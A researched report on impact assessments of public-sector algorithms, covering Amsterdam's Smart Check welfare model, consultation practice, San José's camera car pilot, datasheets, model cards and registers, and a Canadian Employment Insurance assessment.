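After the reweighting, the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, so in this case there was a trade-off. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference grew too. The city did not notice, because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

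Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He argued in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He said such biases would be hard to find. An assessor can't test every combination, because the groups soon become too small to draw conclusions from. But the city had reason to test for bias against parents, since the childcare benefits scandal had been about them. A welfare recipient on the Participation Council might well have suggested this test if the council had still been involved.

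Weerts objects more generally that when developers optimise a model's performance while requiring it to select two groups equally, they don't specify how it should meet that requirement. There are "a billion ways" to do so, and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. In Amsterdam, the reason was a suspicion that past investigators had been unfair to migrants. The reweighting offset the effect of those investigations on one statistic, but nobody had established which of the old labels were wrong.

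### The live pilot

In earlier tests, investigators re-examined applications the city had already handled, with no consequences for the applicants. In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and its scores determined which ones went to the enforcement department.

The pilot took place between the spring and late summer of 2023, but sources differ on the exact dates. According to the Algorithm Register entry, it ran between April and July, and the algorithm went out of use that September. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, and Pulitzer Center says that officials had planned to begin in March. The start may have slipped, or the model may have scored applications for some time before it affected anyone.

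The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra investigations to the training data, in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Errors are far less common among ordinary applicants, so the model overestimated how likely they were and flagged too many people at a threshold of 0.56. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

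The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected once the model met a different mix of applicants, and chance may also have played a part. In a hypothetical pilot that covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged about one in ten, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men. A gap of that size would turn up fairly often even if the model treated both sexes alike, so a few months of data can prove little about a particular group. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement.

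The team did not get them. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, told the council: "I have decided to stop the pilot." (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but also says this was nearly a year after the reporting began in 2023, so the later date looks like a slip.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

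### How biased were the caseworkers?

While developing the model, the city also worked out whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged. Organisations rarely do this before they introduce an algorithm, but without it they can't tell whether the algorithm would make things better or worse. If a model wrongly flags women 10% more often than men, that is a reason to reject it if caseworkers show no such difference, but possibly a reason to adopt it if caseworkers wrongly flag women 30% more often.

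The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction from the first model. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the reweighted model wrongly flagged in the pilot. When the city rejected the reweighted model for this bias, it went back to caseworkers who shared it.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this difficult, since going back to the old process was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, and pointed out that the city had not tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised that the caseworkers discriminated, and said the council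 had always maintained that they did.

Holding the model to a higher standard is partly defensible. A city that introduces a new system chooses to expose people to it, and a faulty model applies the same error to every applicant, while caseworkers differ and can discuss a strange case with each other. But this does not justify ignoring the caseworkers' bias once the city has measured it. In its reply to the court of audit, the executive accepted that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's.

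The comparison was also less reliable than it sounds, because an investigation counts as unjustified only if the investigator finds nothing worth pursuing. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they would record fewer unjustified investigations in that group, and the figures would show a false bias against Dutch applicants. A better test would have several officials judge the same files with names and nationalities removed.

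The city could not directly compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human results from the same months. Pulitzer Center instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but the procedure in the register fits the Lighthouse account better, because the enforcement officer looks only at applications the model has already flagged. If the city had randomly assigned incoming applications to the model or a caseworker, it would have known whether the rise in investigations and the reversed bias came from the model or from a change in who was applying.

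### Whether the assessment worked

On the favourable reading, Amsterdam showed how an assessment should go. The city set out in advance what the model had to achieve, tested it on old cases, tried it on a limited number of new ones and dropped it when it failed. The extra investigations did some harm, but they lasted only a few months, whereas the Dutch tax authority used its childcare benefits model for years. De Koning described the approach as seeing "if it was going to work" rather than insisting that it must.

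The critical reading is that the city consulted the people it planned to profile and then overruled them. De Zwart said that Amsterdam had used everything in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and still gone ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". The council had given its advice in March 2022, two months before the first bias test and more than a year before the pilot. On this reading, following that advice would have avoided most of the trouble. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to have more personal contact with residents.

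The pilot's results supported the council on the risk of discrimination, which Van der Vliet said was one of the reasons for opposing the pilot. The council had also argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights whatever its results. The pilot's failure does not prove this, and the city never accepted it. Groot Wassink told the council that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to object. If the pilot had shown equal error rates and fewer investigations, the city would very likely have kept the model, and the council would still have opposed it.

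The favourable reading has a similar weakness. The DPIA, the FRAIA and the outside reviews all took place before launch, and none of them stopped the project. It ended because of the live results and a politician who was willing to act on them. The case is therefore stronger evidence for small-scale testing with a real possibility of stopping than for the assessments that came first.

A better assessment might have compared Smart Check with more alternatives. The city's register entry lists three advantages over a caseworker doing the same screening: more equal treatment, better detection and fewer unnecessary investigations. The pilot contradicted at least the last two, but the entry still listed them after an update in September 2025. None of the three compares the model with other ways of keeping people out of debt, such as a simpler form or a phone call before the first payment. De Zwart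 instead suggested building an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

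## Consulting the people a decision affects

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to abandon Smart Check but couldn't force it to. This is normal in a consultation, where an organisation asks people what they think of a plan but makes the decision itself.

Officials sometimes use "consultation" to mean other things. A benefits office that only tells applicants a model will score them is informing them. If applicants help choose the model's features or write the letter sent to people it flags, they are taking part in co-design. If they have votes or a veto, the office is sharing the decision. Consent means that each person can refuse on their own behalf, which people can rarely do with these systems. A parent who needs the benefit to pay the rent can't freely refuse the office's software unless there is another way to apply. A parents' association that approves of the model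 hasn't consented for anyone else.

### Five levels and three questions

CECU, the Spanish consumer federation, uses a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The last column of this table applies the scale to a benefits office planning a fraud model.

| Level | What the organisation does | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells people about the system | Publishes its impact assessment |
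| Consult | Collects views, usually once, and keeps full control | Surveys applicants about the planned model |
| Involve | Brings people in throughout and reflects their views, but still decides | Has a parents' group help draft the assessment over several months |
| Collaborate | Shares power at every stage | Sets up a standing board of applicants that helps make the decisions |
| Empower | Leaves the final decision to the public | Gives a citizens' assembly a binding vote on the model |

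An organisation's level depends on what it does with the results of a workshop, not on whether it holds one. Sherry Arnstein, writing about American urban renewal in 1969, drew up a harsher scale, a ladder whose bottom rungs are ways of managing dissent and whose middle rungs are tokenism. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys and one-off consultations about AI on the middle rungs when nobody has an enforceable right to influence the outcome. This ranking describes participants' power fairly, but not always their effect. For example, a survey that leads an office to keep paying people during a check helps them more than an advisory board whose advice is ignored.

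CECU also sets out three questions about any participatory process, drawn from the legal scholars Jocelyn Simonson and K. Sabeel Rahman: how much authority the participants have, including whether they can reject the system; who they are; and when they become involved. A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an office might choose the right people and listen carefully to them, but only after it has signed a five-year contract.

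*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that people mostly took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in building the model. Those are useful stages for people to take part in. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions, and searched mainly in English and German, so the catalogue can't show how common participatory AI projects are.

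### What the law requires

EU law mostly requires only the first level. Under the AI Act, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers, and deployers will have to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Consultation is optional in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The stated purpose of consulting people is to collect relevant information, and the deployer has no duty to reply to those who supply it.

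ENNHRI, the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants the European Commission to require engagement throughout the assessment. It cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, but neither binds a deployer. National authorities may be able to demand more of public bodies, if *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* is right that Article 27 only sets a minimum.

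The GDPR goes a little further. Under Article 35(9), an organisation doing a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or their representatives, "where appropriate". The organisation decides when consultation is appropriate, and it can protect its commercial interests. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities adds that organisations should write down their reasons if they consult nobody or go against what people said. According to CECU, these assessments are often minimal and involve no public participation.

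In Canada, a department that skips consultation loses a few mitigation points but can still go ahead with the system.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, describe Oakland's ordinance on community control of police surveillance as one of the strongest US mechanisms for giving residents a say in what the city buys. But the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the campaigners who had organised for it saw at once that the authorities could use this exception to avoid the process.

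### How to run a consultation

The law leaves the method open, so the quality of a consultation depends on practical choices, starting with whom to invite. CECU recommends a guide by the Danish Institute for Human Rights, in which the assessor maps each group by how much the system affects it and how much influence it has. The groups to look for are those with a lot at stake and hardly any influence. For a benefits model, these might be parents with irregular earnings who struggle with official letters. They are much harder to find than a national charity that already meets the minister.

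Inviting the people a decision affects may not be enough to get them to take part. *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) describes workshops on fairness in AI, one for people who work on the technology and others for young people it affects. Fourteen practitioners attended their workshop, but few young people came to one of theirs. Long events can also be hard to attend. The organisers of a rural poverty project in Argentina had to shorten their three-day workshops because women couldn't stay for the whole programme.

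Organisations often invite charities and campaign groups instead of individuals, which is quicker and sometimes better, since a tenants' union may have seen hundreds of cases. But this risks what the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri call "elite capture of social marginalization", in which only the most privileged members of a disadvantaged group get to speak for it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes that the record should always state when an expert or intermediary stands in for affected people. Readers of a report could then tell whether views attributed to "applicants" came from applicants themselves or from a representative, such as a charity's lawyer.

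The material organisers show participants limits what they can say about the system. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes online workshops with the microlending organisation Kiva, held in two one-hour sessions, the format Kiva's leadership preferred. Participants picked the three fairness factors they thought most important, weighed them against each other and discussed how each choice would affect the different groups involved. They wrote on shared slides or talked while a facilitator took notes and then checked with them that the notes captured the important points. The exercise suits a team that wants to know which kind of fairness to measure, but participants who objected to using an algorithm at all would have had to raise that unprompted.

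Staff attend these meetings as part of their jobs, but an applicant may lose a shift and have to pay a babysitter. CECU argues for compensating participants and suggests that governments could fund this from fines on large technology companies or taxes on firms whose products put rights at risk. Public funding would also help small companies that might otherwise find consultation too expensive, and make participants less dependent on the organisation they are supposed to criticise.

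Finally, the organisation has to reply to the people it consulted. CECU calls for some acknowledgement of how the input affected the decision even at the "consult" level, partly because people who never hear back stop coming. A useful reply is specific. If a tenant says that one missed payment can start an eviction, "Concerns about hardship noted" doesn't tell them what the office will do. The office can write that it will keep paying during checks, or explain why it won't.

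### San José's camera car

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether object-recognition software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. From December, a city-owned car with half a dozen cameras drove through one district in the south of the city, and four companies ran the footage through their systems to detect potholes, dumped rubbish and vehicles with people living in them. Reports differ on whether tents were already included or about to be added. One company's software searched for clues such as litter on the road, rows of parked recreational vehicles (RVs) or a coffee maker on a dashboard, according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* (2024).

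San José had about 6,300 homeless residents, roughly 70% of whom lived outdoors or in vehicles. The city's chief information officer said the city received thousands of calls a year about vehicles that looked abandoned, and that knowing which were occupied would help it decide where to send outreach workers. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". Earlier that year, at the mayor's urging, the council had agreed to develop new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools.

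The city's digital privacy office expected trouble and was already working on an assessment with the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society, which favours long engagement with affected communities. The assessment would let local organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope, and the city meant to use their feedback before adopting the technology more widely. Young and Kneese (2025) give the lab's account of what happened in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*.

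Many residents feared that the city would use the system to punish people for living in vehicles and tents instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also talked about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and the lack of mental health support, and questioned whether the city was doing enough to prevent displacement. Changing the software could not have solved these problems, but they affect whether people would benefit from being found, because outreach workers can't offer a shelter bed if none is available.

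Most of those who raised concerns with the lab worked for immigrant rights. The city contacted organisations representing homeless people, but Young and Kneese don't mention any session with people who lived in the vehicles. Governing interviewed one of them, Tami Rule, 56, who had moved into an RV after a fire destroyed the couple's apartment. Rule worried most about strangers gawking at the belongings stacked outside, but wouldn't have minded if the footage helped somebody understand what living in a camper was like. Rule's worry was more personal than those in the assessment, and Rule's view of the cameras was more mixed.

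During the assessment, the *Guardian* ran a front-page story by Todd Feathers that described the pilot as the first of its kind in the country. The reaction was quick and angry, and one advocacy group called the project dystopian. The city said it would reassess the pilot, then shifted its focus from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority in the assessment.

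### What the assessment can take credit for

Young and Kneese give most of the credit to the *Guardian*, which brought many of the concerns residents had already raised to a large audience, and the city responded. They conclude that organisations often react more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented community concerns. Their conclusion is more believable because the assessment was their own lab's, and they had reason to call it a success.

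Another possible explanation is that the software didn't work. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the city's own evaluation. The systems found potholes with 97% accuracy and RVs with 70%, but they were right about lived-in vehicles only 12.5% of the time. That is a poor basis for either outreach or towing, so the city might have dropped this use even if nobody had complained. The summary attributes the removal of encampment detection to limited capacity and privacy concerns. Public input was one of the evaluation's four criteria, but that doesn't show how much it counted.

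It is also a little unclear how far the scope changed. GZERO Media's *Can AI fix your city* reports that officials scrapped their plans to collect data on vehicles used as shelters. But the City of San José's September 2025 press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still lists lived-in vehicles among the things the AI is "trained to spot". That wording may be out of date, since StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* mentions only hazards such as potholes, dumping and debris in the second phase.

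The people in the vehicles may not have gained much either way. In November 2024 the city announced a pilot to enforce parking rules against oversized and lived-in vehicles, after staff had identified more than 900 of them in two months, according to the broadcaster KRON4's *San Jose launches pilot program to address oversized and lived-in vehicles*. The city apparently didn't need the cameras for the enforcement that residents had feared.

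The assessment probably didn't cause the decision to stop looking for people's homes. It more likely influenced what replaced that use, because it had already shown the city that residents cared about road safety. Young and Kneese also argue that hearing from residents makes city workers more sensitive to public concerns, which is plausible but hard to check. They recommend that future assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and publish early findings, since their partners in the city thought a public assessment could have answered some of the points in the story. They also suggest working with journalists, but admit that this could conflict with the close partnership that gives assessors access to a system.

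The city consulted again in 2025, this time about the road safety version, through two webinars aimed at groups such as cycling clubs, a table at a car-free street festival and a survey. In an article for US Ignite, a non-profit supporting the project, Lizzette Arias reports that respondents were comfortable with the AI only if humans oversaw it. According to a caption in the same article, however, the planned system does not need a human to verify what the AI "sees". Arias also presents face blurring as a response to residents' privacy concerns, but the city had already promised it by April 2024 in its *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*. The project team put more emphasis on bike lanes after the feedback. This may be a real effect of consultation, but it is unsurprising because the webinars were aimed at groups such as cycling clubs.

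### Is consultation just for show?

Critics call this "participation washing", in which an organisation cites its consultation to defend a decision it had already made. Pandey and Saxena argue that it keeps happening, even when officials mean well, because an agency has to prove that it consulted. It therefore counts who attended, sorts the comments into themes and files a report. Such a report can easily include a request to blur faces, but it has no category for a demand not to deploy the system, and usually nobody in the room has the power to grant that demand. The record is otherwise accurate but leaves out the main objection. Amsterdam's later description of the Participation Council's "valuable input" fits this pattern.

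Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents from three American cases, including Detroit's police surveillance programme, Project Green Light. They argue that the process in Detroit was fully documented but changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organised against the city's use of facial recognition for years, described being "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider it a harm in itself to ask people for their views repeatedly without responding to them, separate from the system's own effects.

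They chose the cases to illustrate different forms of the problem and treat Oakland's partial success as consistent with their theory, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against that theory. The study shows how objections disappear more clearly than how often they do. On frequency, they cite a review of more than 80 papers, which found that most participatory projects only consulted people and gave them no real power. Those consultations may still have had an effect, but any effect depended on the organisation's goodwill.

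To remedy this, the organisation could publish every substantial objection in the participants' own words, including calls to stop, next to a reply from a named official. Pandey and Saxena would probably regard this as one more form for the agency to fill in, and it wouldn't give anyone a veto, but it would at least have made Amsterdam's omission much harder.

The best argument for consulting people is that they know things the assessors don't. CECU retells the story of a land conflict around a Brazilian sugar mill, which shows how much the findings can depend on who asks. Auditors hired by PepsiCo spent three days at each of three mill sites, focusing on legal compliance, and reported no evidence of land or human rights violations. A local organisation and Oxfam interviewed 60 members of the fishing communities, along with officials and civil society groups, and concluded that the evictions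 had broken Brazilian law. Neither assessment was neutral, and the mill refused to take part in the second. But three days at each site with a focus on compliance was a poor way to learn about evictions that the communities had been documenting for years.

In San José, Ala'a Kolkaila, a fellow in the mayor's office, started by studying the city's service requests to see what the cameras should look for. As Kolkaila explains in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, those records show where people complain, which is not necessarily where the problems are, because someone has to notice a problem, know how to report it and take the time. Even a perfect analysis of the complaints could have missed neighbourhoods where people had given up complaining. When the city asked residents directly, they named uneven pavements and overgrown plants.

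### Unrepresentative or opposed in advance

Other critics think organisations listen too much to whoever turns up. The answers do depend on who is asked. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, recruited 197 paid participants online, balanced by ethnicity and age. Each read five short descriptions of possible AI uses, said whether anyone should develop them, gave a reason and named something that would change their mind. About half the participants judged AI in professional roles, including a system that decides who is eligible for government benefits.

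People accepted these professional uses less readily than personal ones such as a nutrition planner, and disagreed about them more. Participants who weren't men and those who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting. A benefits office that recruited through a digital rights group would therefore probably hear more opposition than one that recruited in its own waiting room. When people rejected a use, they relied more on rules than when they accepted one. One such rule was that a human should do this work, an objection that a developer can't answer by making the model more accurate.

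Affected people may also want opposite things. While advocates in San José worried about towing, students at a local high school pressed the city to ban RVs nearby, saying that homeless people had broken into school buildings and left needles on lunch tables. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for giving communities real power over AI but accepts that participation may have limits in healthcare or criminal justice, where systems need technical oversight and someone has to be legally accountable.

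The complaint that participants are opposed in advance is weaker, because project managers are usually in favour in advance and nobody suggests excluding them. Leaving out opponents also makes an assessment worse. In Guatemala, consultants assessing the human rights impact of the Marlin gold mine recorded more than 250 hours of interviews, but the communities most opposed to the mine, who probably had the most to tell them, refused to take part.

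Random selection can help make the group consulted more representative. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had 99 members, meant to reflect the population, and its recommendations led to a draft law and a referendum in 2018. CECU thinks similar assemblies could decide which uses of AI should be off limits. They would work less well for a single system, because random selection can miss the people that system affects most. If San José had picked 99 residents at random, it could have expected fewer than one of them to be homeless.

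How representative the participants need to be depends on what the organisation wants to learn. One tenant is enough to establish that a missed payment can lead to an eviction, even if that tenant is atypical or hates the whole project, because the office can check the claim. To find out whether tenants would accept the model, the office needs to hear from many more of them. In many consultations, officials confuse these two questions and dismiss a correct warning because the person who gave it didn't speak for everyone.

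## What is written down and who can read it

A tenant may explain in a workshop that one missed payment can lead to an eviction, but the warning will affect later decisions only if somebody records it where the decision-makers will look. Documentation is the written record an organisation keeps of a system, its tests and its expected effects, and its contents should depend on who will read it.

Different readers need different information about a benefits office's fraud model. Developers who inherit the model need technical detail, such as which records their predecessors trained it on and how they filled in missing incomes. An outside reviewer needs test results and the reasons for each choice, including the options the team rejected. A regulator needs to know which official is responsible and how the office meets each legal duty. A parent whose payment has stopped wants to know whether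 the model affected that decision and how to get the money back. A leaflet short and clear enough for the parent would leave out the evidence the reviewer needs to check.

### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed them because machine learning had no standard way to record where data came from. The dataset's creator answers questions in seven groups, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists as motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. In the benefits office's datasheet, the answers about collection should show that investigators had checked some groups more closely than others, which would warn developers that the labels might be biased. Researchers have since written versions for art, health and speech data.

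In *Datasheets for datasets help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and had them think aloud while they used it to solve a machine-learning problem. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the rest. The study was small, and noticing a problem does not mean fixing it. Many real datasets also lack a finished datasheet like the one Boyd provided. *TEDI* (2025) applied 143 questions to the documentation of more than 100 datasets that combine media such as images and text, and found that many did not meet minimum ethical standards. Some of their creators may have acted more ethically than the documentation suggests, but a developer choosing a dataset cannot tell.

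A model card does the same job for a trained model. It typically covers how the model works, how well it performs, which uses its developers intended and which they consider out of scope. The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but some were much more informative than others. The researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding them was moderately correlated with higher weekly downloads. That gives developers a reason to write cards, but doesn't show that anyone used the models more carefully.

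A smaller follow-up, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. Only about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how someone can work out why the model produced a particular output. A benefits office needs those two sections most, because it has to know whether the model suits its purpose and whether staff can explain a decision. They are also harder to write, because a developer already knows the architecture but has to imagine what other people might do with the model.

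Most documentation tools have had little testing. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. The reviewers used a generous standard, counting even hypothetical case studies as evidence. Most of the tools were for designers and developers, and few were for the people a system affects.

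### Public registers

Datasheets and model cards describe components of a system, such as its data and its model. They would not normally mention that an office stops payments when the model flags someone, because the office makes that decision. The impact assessment covers it, and a public register lets outsiders find the assessment, or at least learn that the system exists.

Canadian departments must publish their completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. Since the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), they have had to publish it before launching the system. Readers get the whole questionnaire, with the points for each answer.

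The Dutch and British registers instead use a form written for the register. A Dutch entry covers the algorithm's purpose, its data, the role of humans and how risks are managed, and names any impact assessments. How useful an entry is depends on whether it is kept up to date. The Algorithm Register entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check is marked "out of use" but gives no reason why the city stopped the pilot, and it still describes the evaluation as upcoming. The entry links to the data protection assessment but names the human rights assessment without linking to it.

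Records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) have two tiers. The first is a few sentences for the general public. The second is for journalists, campaigners and other specialists, and covers who is responsible, the process the tool replaced, the alternatives the team considered, how people can appeal, and the risks. Central government bodies must publish a record once they pilot or use a tool that significantly influences decisions about members of the public or interacts with them directly. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a team that abandons a tool before the pilot isn't expected to publish anything, so the public can't learn from plans that were dropped early because of an assessment.

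The Dutch and UK registers have both grown quickly. The Dutch register had 675 entries at the start of 2025, according to a government letter to parliament, and 1,450 in June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). More than half of the 1,450 are in the category "other algorithms", which includes software that blacks out names in documents. Only 41 are high-risk AI systems. The UK register had 59 records in May 2025, according to the blog Data in government (2025), and *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a later total of 125.

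It is less clear who benefits from algorithm registers. The Dutch government's letter describes its register as primarily for citizens but increasingly useful to public bodies, regulators and researchers. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) found that oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs did not find registers useful, and that public bodies disclosed information selectively. But having to fill in an entry might make those bodies more careful, so Nieuwenhuizen calls registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Compact points out that a citizen whose request an office has refused wants to know why, and a general description of the software can't explain that.

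### One Canadian assessment

Employment Insurance pays benefits to Canadians who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, the department recalculates the benefit, which may rise, fall or stay the same. About 300,000 recalculations a year were creating a backlog, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict the result for old claims, so it could close those with no expected change and give officers more time for the others. Its 20-page assessment appeared on the Open Government Portal in April 2024.

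Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* explains why the department wanted the model and what its three predictions are. It also identifies the worst case, in which the model predicts "no change" for someone who is owed more money. Staff check a random sample of the "no change" files by hand. Most usefully for claimants, the project description states that an officer goes ahead with the recalculation if a client asks about their file. But the system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, where the department has no duty to tell claimants that it uses a model, so those who are owed more money may never find out that they should ask.

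The department's reasoning is much harder to find. It answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical tasks. The questions included why it preferred automation to the alternatives, why the effects would be brief and reversible, and why the model would have little impact on people's rights, equality, dignity and privacy. The paragraph is a reasonable answer to the question about benefits, but it has nothing to do with equality. The department wrote "No trade-offs" when asked about trade-offs between claimants' interests and the programme's objectives.

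The department gives only one accuracy figure, saying the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims whose benefits don't change. This could mean that 90% of the files the model closes needed no change. In that case, of every 1,000 files closed, 100 should have led to a change in benefit, and some of those claimants would be underpaid. It could also mean that the model recognises 90% of the files that need no change, in which case the figure doesn't show how many underpaid people the model misses. The department nevertheless rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact".

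The assessment doesn't name any of the features the model uses, even though its list of Level I requirements includes publishing "the principal factors behind a decision". Its two-sentence answer to the question about criteria is that a team developed the model with stakeholders inside the programme and applied a random forest (a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees) to the programme's data. The same two sentences appear in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog*, which describes an earlier model.

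Some answers also conflict. The department denied that the model would be difficult to explain, but conceded that the system can't give reasons for its recommendations. It stated that the model interfaces with other IT systems, then claimed a mitigation point for using the data in a closed system with no connection to any other. It had a process for testing the data for bias but did not publish it. It consulted nobody outside government and did no gender-based analysis of the data.

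An outsider can't tell from this document whether the low rating is right, but that doesn't mean the model is harmful. Underpaid claimants were waiting in the same backlog as everyone else, and they benefit if the model finds them sooner. The department may also have done better work than it wrote down.

### Assessments by machine

Language models offer a better way to save effort than copying a paragraph six times. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025), journalists at the US broadcaster NPR, reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product changes. Until recently, human reviewers had done almost all of these assessments, which cover privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. According to TipRanks, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an "instant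 decision" with a list of risks and the requirements to meet before launch.

Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the internal documents included sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Products in the EU follow a separate process, which Heise's *Internal documents* attributes to stricter law. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, Meta also claimed that language models were beginning to outperform humans in "select policy areas".

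Meta plans to have people describe a product and to automate the judgment. A government department could do the reverse by having a chatbot draft all the answers from the project plan for an official to sign. Either approach saves time and might produce more consistent results, since a model isn't affected by fatigue and can compare all the answers with one another. A language model would probably have caught the contradiction about the closed system.

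How much it matters who writes an assessment depends on its purpose. If the aim is to inform outsiders, it doesn't matter much who writes it, provided it is accurate. But the UK government recommends completing an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) record even when a team can't publish any of it, because this makes people think through the risks and who is accountable for them. A team that delegates the writing loses much of that benefit and may save little time. Most teams need only three to five hours to write an ATRS record once they have the information. Gathering it takes longer, because it means talking to suppliers and to the staff who use the tool.

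The Canadian example suggests that people can also write answers by hand without thinking about them, but readers can at least notice the repeated paragraph. A language model would have produced six fluent and different paragraphs, including a plausible one on equality, and nobody outside the department could have known that the team had never discussed equality. It would be safer for the team to write its own answers about effects on people and then use software to look for gaps and contradictions.

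### Publication or confidentiality

The best argument for publishing assessments in full is that outsiders can then find mistakes like these. A summary would probably have included the conclusion of "little to no impact" but not the reasoning that fails to support it. Officials have several reasons for withholding material, some better than others.

One reason to withhold a system's rules is to prevent gaming, where people change their behaviour to avoid a flag. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), Canada's immigration department (IRCC) describes two tools that pick out routine work permit applications and approve their eligibility, leaving the final decision to an officer. The answers are much fuller than those for the Employment Insurance model, but the department withholds the rules themselves "to safeguard the integrity of the immigration system". This is plausible,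 since an applicant who knew exactly what counts as routine could tailor the form to match. But the department answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm would be "a (trade) secret", so it received no risk points for secrecy.

The gaming argument applies only to facts that people can change or fake. Learning that the Dutch childcare benefits model used citizenship would not have helped anyone cheat it, and publishing that fact might have exposed the discrimination years earlier. For most other cases, the UK government suggests giving less technical detail while still explaining how the tool fits into the decision.

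Security is a weaker reason for withholding information. The UK government calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and argues that if a general description makes a tool vulnerable, the tool probably needs fixing anyway. It is also sceptical about trade secrets as a reason. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) warns that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the records. The government expects companies that sell such tools to public bodies to accept this level of openness, and wants buyers to say so when they invite bids.

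The hardest objection to answer is that publishing assessments discourages candour. If an official writes "we expect ten families to lose their homes", newspapers could report it and lawyers could use it as evidence. The UK guidance warns teams that a record may attract media attention and advises them to have it approved first by senior leaders and the communications team, who would be unlikely to leave that sentence in. The Living Library's *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard* reports that police officers interviewed about the standard worried that readers would overestimate the dangers of a tool if nobody compared it with existing methods. That is a reason to publish more, including the error rate of the old process.

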